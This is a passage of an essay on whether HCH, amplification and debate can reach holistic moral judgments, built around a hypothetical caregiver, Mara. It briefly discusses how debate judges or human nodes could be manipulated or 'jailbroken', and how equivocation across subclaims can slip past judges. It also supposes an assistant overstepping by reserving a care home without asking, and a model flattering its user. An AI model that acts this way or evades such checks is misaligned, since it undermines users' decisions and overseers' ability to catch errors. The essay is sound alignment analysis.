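If the root judges the whole case itself, what is the tree for? Charlie Steiner asked a similar question about debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on an AI system trained by debate. When UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, posted a version online, Steiner asked in response why anyone needs more than direct human supervision if the human input is good. A co-author gave two reasons. Debaters can point out flaws that a judge can recognize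 but would not have found. The judge also has to rule on only one subclaim, because the debaters have picked out the one that matters.

The first reason is a good answer to a holist. Someone who read about the evening in hospital and gave no thought to the father's apology can still judge whether the apology released Mara from her promise once an assistant raises the question. The second reason works only if a ruling on one subclaim is good evidence about the whole, which holists deny.

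If a case is too long for the root to read, the root can't judge all of it, but nodes lower down can judge large pieces. In a forum exchange about HCH, one defender imagined an army of clones looking for a place to live. Some clones each check one feature of a neighbourhood, such as its safety. Another clone combines the reports on that neighbourhood into a "holistic judgment", and others compare neighbourhoods in pairs until one is left.

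A tree of subquestions about a national dementia policy could treat families as neighbourhoods, though whoever judges a family should read about it directly instead of collecting reports. That person would then consider the refused operation and the promise together. But counting the families who may use care homes would not settle the policy. Someone would still have to decide, for example, how much young taxpayers owe to old strangers, and would know the families only through reports. And if the tree compared policies in pairs, the winner might depend on the order of the comparisons, as it did with Mara's three options.

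### Long thoughts in short stints

The clones came up because a critic in the same exchange had asked why anyone expects HCH to match one person who thinks for a long time, when HCH adds people without giving any of them longer to think. Another participant compared HCH to "an infinite bureaucracy" in which everyone thinks briefly and has underlings who do the same.

Defenders mostly accepted this. One called the comparison with long thought an intuition pump, and said the argument for safety depends only on the claim that a large team of copies of a non-expert could be as capable as an expert. Another said you could think of HCH as one person thinking for a long time if all went well, but nobody knew whether it would.

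A better argument for the defender is that nodes can pass on notes. The first node reads Mara's pages, thinks for a few minutes and writes down how far it has got. It sends the pages, its notes and the original question to a copy of itself, which thinks further, improves the notes and passes everything to another copy. The first copy to reach a satisfactory answer returns it, and each node above repeats that answer. HCH already permits this, since a chain is a tree in which each node asks one question. People do much the same when they think about something for a week. They sleep, go to work, forget most of what they thought, and start again from what they remember or wrote down.

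This is slow for human nodes. Suppose Mara's pages contain 2,000 words and the notes 500, and a node reads 250 words a minute. It spends ten minutes reading and perhaps two writing, which leaves three of its fifteen minutes for new thought. Forty hours of new thought would take 800 nodes and 200 hours of work. The notes can't grow much, because at 1,750 words reading would take all fifteen minutes. Language models read much faster, so this matters less for them.

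A more lasting difficulty is that thinking about a question for a long time changes the thinker. Suppose one reader has been thinking about Mara's family since Monday. By Thursday, Mara's brother no longer seems selfish, and he has begun to sound frightened when he talks about the promise. The first reader can write "He is frightened too", but the next reader will read this as a claim to accept or doubt, and may not hear the fear in the brother's words. The textbook exercise that Stuhlmüller expected to be hard to split raises the same problem, and skills such as Harth's primitives are even harder to put in a note.

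A good writer can point the next reader to what changed her mind, which is more useful than only recording her conclusion. She might write, "Read what her brother says again, and imagine that he can't bear to visit." The reader may then understand in two minutes what took her four days. But people often don't know what changed their minds, so they can't always do this.

Passing notes to a fresh reader also has an advantage over having one person think the whole case through. Someone who decides on Monday that Mara's father was a bully may read everything else that week in that light. A fresh reader is less likely to, especially if the notes present the evidence before the conclusion. The closest experiment, the programmers' relay, had discouraging results, but computer code has to be exactly right, and a verdict on Mara's case might still be sound if more information is lost between turns.

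### What do larger nodes cost?

If nodes lack context and time, designers can give them more of both. Christiano's original definition of considered judgment, which led to HCH, allowed a person a few days for each question, as well as tools such as programming, experiment and conversation. Someone with three days could read Mara's pages several times, sleep on them, and feel the kinds of sympathy that develop slowly.

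Distillation needs many answers to learn from, however. If people supply 10,000 of them, the cost rises quickly.

| Budget per answer | What a node could read about Mara | Total human time |
|---|---|---|
| 90 seconds | A short summary | 250 hours |
| 15 minutes | All her pages, once | 2,500 hours |
| Three eight-hour days | Her pages many times, and much else | 240,000 hours |

The last figure is more than a century of full-time work. Using models for most of the nodes would save much of that time, but small nodes are also meant to make the tree safer, because a person can check a fifteen-minute step in about fifteen minutes. Checking a three-day judgment might take three days, and the checker might then simply disagree.

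Short inputs also leave less room for manipulation. In the discussion of the debate sketch, Wei Dai, who has long written about AI and philosophy, worried that an unusual input could confuse a human judge or even "jailbreak" one, as some prompts get language models to abandon their rules. A manipulator has many more chances to do this if the judge reads for three days rather than reading 400 characters.

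But small nodes have a safety problem of their own. UK AISI warns that an argument may define the same term differently in different subclaims. If each judge sees only one subclaim, they may all accept what they see even though the argument is invalid. For example, one subclaim might be that Mara's father would be better off in a home, where "better off" means calmer. Another might be that Mara's promise no longer binds her if he would be better off there, where "better off" means living as he would have chosen. Both could be true without releasing Mara from her promise. A judge who saw both would have a good chance of noticing the change in meaning. Some debate protocols catch this by cross-examining the debaters, but the prover-estimator version does not.

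A sensible designer would probably give nodes budgets of different sizes. A node that checks whether the father has ever stayed in a home needs only a small one, while the f1 node and the root may need all of Mara's pages and an afternoon. The safety argument for small nodes would then cover only the factual parts of the tree. For the moral parts, people would have to trust a few large judgments they could not easily inspect, which concedes quite a lot to the holist.

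### Leaving the decision to Mara

Defenders can also question the standard the tree has to meet. If HCH's answer is a human's enlightened judgment by definition, as Christiano proposed, then the tree can't be wrong about Mara. But the person whose copies fill the tree could read all of Mara's pages herself, consider the tree's verdict and reasons, and reject them. The verdict would then hardly be her judgment, despite the definition. The holist can take J(x) to be that person's own verdict on the whole case, and so doesn't need a moral truth beyond it.

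Christiano also has a more modest aim, usually called intent alignment, which requires only that an AI system try to do what its user wants. A system that misjudges what the user wants can still be aligned in this sense. He also wants such systems to be corrigible, which for him includes helping people stay informed, correct mistakes and remain in control.

On this standard, the root can work out what Mara would want from an assistant now without deciding whether she may move her father. She would probably want to know that the calm week matters, that her brother could help, and what the nearest home is like at night. She would not want the assistant to book a permanent place without asking her. A tree could do all this well even if its judgments about promises were poor.

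But the assistant still has to choose what to tell her, and if its tree misses the calm week, it will not mention that week. It must also recognize which decisions are Mara's. If she asks it to arrange some options, it might reserve a trial month in a home, not realizing that to her this would already break the promise. As with Armstrong's pigeon, it can ask when it is unsure, but that helps only if it is unsure in the cases where it would otherwise make a mistake.

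Some defenders of intent alignment think an assistant could identify moral considerations its user has missed. If you ask someone whether "the right thing to do" includes considerations she hasn't thought of yet, she will say yes, so an assistant that follows her meaning will look for them. This is a good reason to expect the assistant to try, but the holist doubts that a tree of subquestions would find those considerations and weigh them well.

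### Can hard moral questions wait?

Leaving decisions to people is more attractive if the people will eventually reach good answers. Dai (2019), in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, thinks that a good long-term future depends on answering many hard philosophical questions correctly, and that most routes to doing so will probably go wrong somewhere. He lists five:

- People solve the important problems first and program in the answers.
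- People come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that in.
- AI systems learn philosophy from people, or use simulations of people to do it.
- Everyone agrees to stop technological progress after AI arrives, and people spend thousands or millions of years reflecting.
- Corrigible AI systems keep their users safe until enough of those users have worked out the answers.

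HCH would be one way to use simulated people, while Christiano's modest aim fits the route through corrigible systems. Dai has doubts about these routes because developers compete, coordination is difficult, and people's values can easily go wrong.

The AI safety researcher William Saunders asked whether a pretty good future requires so much philosophy, even if the best possible future does. Dai agreed that people might get lucky but thought it unwise to rely on luck. Saunders accepted that this justified putting more effort into philosophy, because so much value is at stake, but he didn't think it showed that a pretty good future is out of reach without it.

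His distinction also matters for Mara. If she moves her father and visits often, or keeps him at home with her brother's help, either choice may be acceptable. A tree that can't rank these two options might still reliably exclude the terrible ones, such as pulling her son out of school altogether. The holist objection is then most serious if trees make large mistakes, which a detail like the respite week can cause.

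Rohin Shah was the most optimistic about corrigible systems, provided that enough of the people overseeing them cared about getting these questions right. Dai replied that a corrigible system will have to ask its user many questions, and that these may corrupt the user's values. An assistant trying to understand the promise might ask Mara, "Did your father often bully you?" She may never have thought of him that way, and may be unable to stop once she has. Shah answered that a thought like this could also corrupt someone who had it without any AI, and that the system could hold back risky questions until it and its overseer had a theory of which ones were risky. But developing that theory is hard philosophy, and he and Dai disagreed about how much an AI system could help with it.

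Dai expected AI to speed up technology more than philosophy, because experiments can correct mistakes in technology and philosophy has nothing comparable. Shah thought AI systems might end up with roughly the human mix of abilities, and noted that the internet contains a lot of philosophy to learn from. Dai agreed that this might happen but thought it was risky to rely on, since nobody understands how people became able to do philosophy. Shah called this a strong argument. He also removed his optimism from the newsletter summary he was writing, because he lacked good arguments for it.

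Shah conceded that if an AI system has to make progress through human reasoning, as in iterated amplification, the lack of experimental checks is a reason for pessimism about whether it could work out how philosophy should be done. Deferring moral questions to a later and larger tree therefore gives little reassurance unless something else improves in the meantime, such as the people the tree copies.

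Dai has become more pessimistic about timing. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, he says he thinks some AI risks other than takeover probably can't be reduced to an acceptable level without a decades-long pause in AI development. One of his examples is the welfare of AI systems, which may depend on understanding consciousness.

Mara can't pause for decades. While she waits, her son misses more school, and in a year her father may be unable to say what he wants. Waiting also favours keeping the promise, because her father stays at home until somebody decides otherwise. Deferral works best for questions that nobody has to act on yet, such as what people should do with other planets.

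### Questions with costly answers and questions with none

The designers of amplification expected its trees to contain value judgments, but UK AISI's debate sketch excludes such judgments. The system in the sketch does research for an AI company, on tasks that would take people 5 to 15 days, and the institute expects moral and emotional biases to cause less trouble in this setting.

The sketch compares debate with an imaginary computation that would develop every argument and counterargument and ask a simulated human judge about every path. This computation is about as close as debate comes to HCH. The institute hypothesizes that it would usually reach the truth within this limited domain, and that a debate following one path could give the same answer with less computation. But the institute acknowledges that people may know some truths only through heuristics learned from many examples,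 and that no step-by-step argument would establish them. Holists think moral truths are often of this kind.

In the discussion of the sketch, Dai argued that philosophy depends on the path people take, because they accept bad arguments and are then hard to talk out of them. The process may therefore not withstand much outside pressure. Geoffrey Irving, one of the sketch's authors, was more hopeful and compared philosophical theories to Newtonian physics. Newton's theory is wrong at extreme speeds and scales, but its limits began to show long before anyone had a replacement. If people know roughly where a theory has worked, a debater can argue that a question lies outside that range, and the system can decline to answer.

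For Mara, a node might report that ordinary ideas about promises depend on the other person being able to change his mind and release you, and that they may not settle a case in which he no longer can. That answer is honest and useful. Similarly, the prover-estimator protocol is meant to return no answer to questions where small changes in probability would alter the conclusion. Irving accepts that this would limit what people could use such systems for, but thinks people have a chance of managing anyway. But Mara would still have to decide, and people most want help with close moral cases.

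Dai replied that decision theory, which studies how agents should choose, is much more confused than the comparison with physics suggests. Another commenter, Martín Soto, who is a technical adviser on safety protocols at the same institute according to SCAI's *Martin Soto* (2025), then proposed separating questions whose true answer takes a lot of computation to find from questions that have no true answer. With the second kind, people can only weigh their intuitions against each other to discover what they want to do. Soto thinks ethics consists of questions of this kind. He agrees that choosing the wrong kind of moral deliberation could waste most of the value of the future, but regards this as a separate problem from getting debate to work.

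His distinction is a sensible way to sort Mara's subquestions. There are true answers to whether her father would be calmer in a home and how far behind her son has fallen at school, though it may take a long stay to find out the first. Whether the promise still binds her would be a subjective call, which could be left to people rather than the tree.

Many holists would reject this account of ethics, because they agree with McDowell that a good person knows what to do. They think the question about the promise has a true answer, and that a tree of small nodes is a poor way to look for it.

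Even if Soto is right about ethics, we can't treat the choice of how to deliberate morally as a separate problem when we use amplification to answer moral questions. Dividing Mara's question among five nodes is already a kind of moral deliberation, and holists think it is a bad kind. If her question has no true answer, how people deliberate matters even more, because they can't defend a strange procedure by showing that it finds the truth. Soto's reply therefore answers the holist objection for debate about AI research, but not for a tree that answers questions about promises.

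### Training whole judgments

A designer persuaded by the objection could train a model on whole judgments instead. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, suggested one way to do this in *A proposal for importing society's values*, published in *Musings on the Alignment Problem* in March 2023. Groups of people would deliberate about questions of value, and a language model would learn from their deliberations how to address new ones.

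Leike was thinking of questions that AI systems already face, such as whether to refuse a request for a racist joke or how to answer someone who asks about abortion. He also had in mind harder future questions, such as which scientific research to pursue. He presented the proposal as his own idea rather than his employer's plan, and hoped for something people could build fairly soon that would be much better than what existed at the time.

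If a group discussed a family like Mara's, every member could read all the pages. One member might have cared for a parent with dementia, and another might have broken a solemn promise and regretted it. Unlike copies of one person, they could notice what the others miss. The model would learn from their arguments about whole cases, including the moments when somebody changed their mind.

A model trained on group discussions would be less reliable on questions unlike those the groups had discussed. It could also learn what such discussions sound like without learning which remarks deserved to change anyone's mind. The method also depends on people being able to deliberate well about the question. No group could read the records of every family affected by a national policy, so its members would again need summaries, or assistants who divided up the work.

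Anthropic describes a more direct approach to training judgment in the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026. It generally prefers to cultivate good values and judgment in Claude rather than give it strict rules, though it keeps a few absolute prohibitions. Anthropic uses the constitution at various stages of training. *Constitutional AI Alignment* contrasts this document of about 22,000 words with an earlier set of principles written as short statements, such as "I prioritize the good of humanity over my own interests."

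This fits McDowell's view that a teacher must rely on the learner to catch on. A human node would need almost six fifteen-minute sittings just to read the constitution, whereas a trained model can apply what it learned to every case without rereading the document. It can also read all of Mara's pages at once, so nobody has to decide beforehand which facts the f1 node should see.

If a model judged Mara's case whole, people would lose some ability to see how it reached its verdict. Its explanation may be fluent but leave out what actually swayed the verdict. In an experiment by Radhakrishnan and colleagues, answering subquestions in isolation reduced this problem. Libert and colleagues also found that reading the whole case doesn't make a model's verdicts steady.

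Training may also interfere with the judgment it is supposed to improve. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* argues that training an AI system to be more aligned can suppress or distort its philosophical reasoning, because good reasoning might lead the system away from what people want. A model that learned never to upset users might tell Mara that any choice she makes out of love is right, which would comfort her but not help her find out whether she is free of the promise. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* treats alignment as partly a philosophical problem, and perhaps especially an ethical one, so better training methods alone may not be enough.

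A designer can combine trained judgment with a tree. The root could be a model trained on whole cases, with small nodes to look for facts it has missed and to criticize its draft verdict. If one of them reported that Mara's father had been calm in respite care, anybody could check that on page three. But to check how the root weighed that week against the promise, someone would have to read the rest of her pages too.
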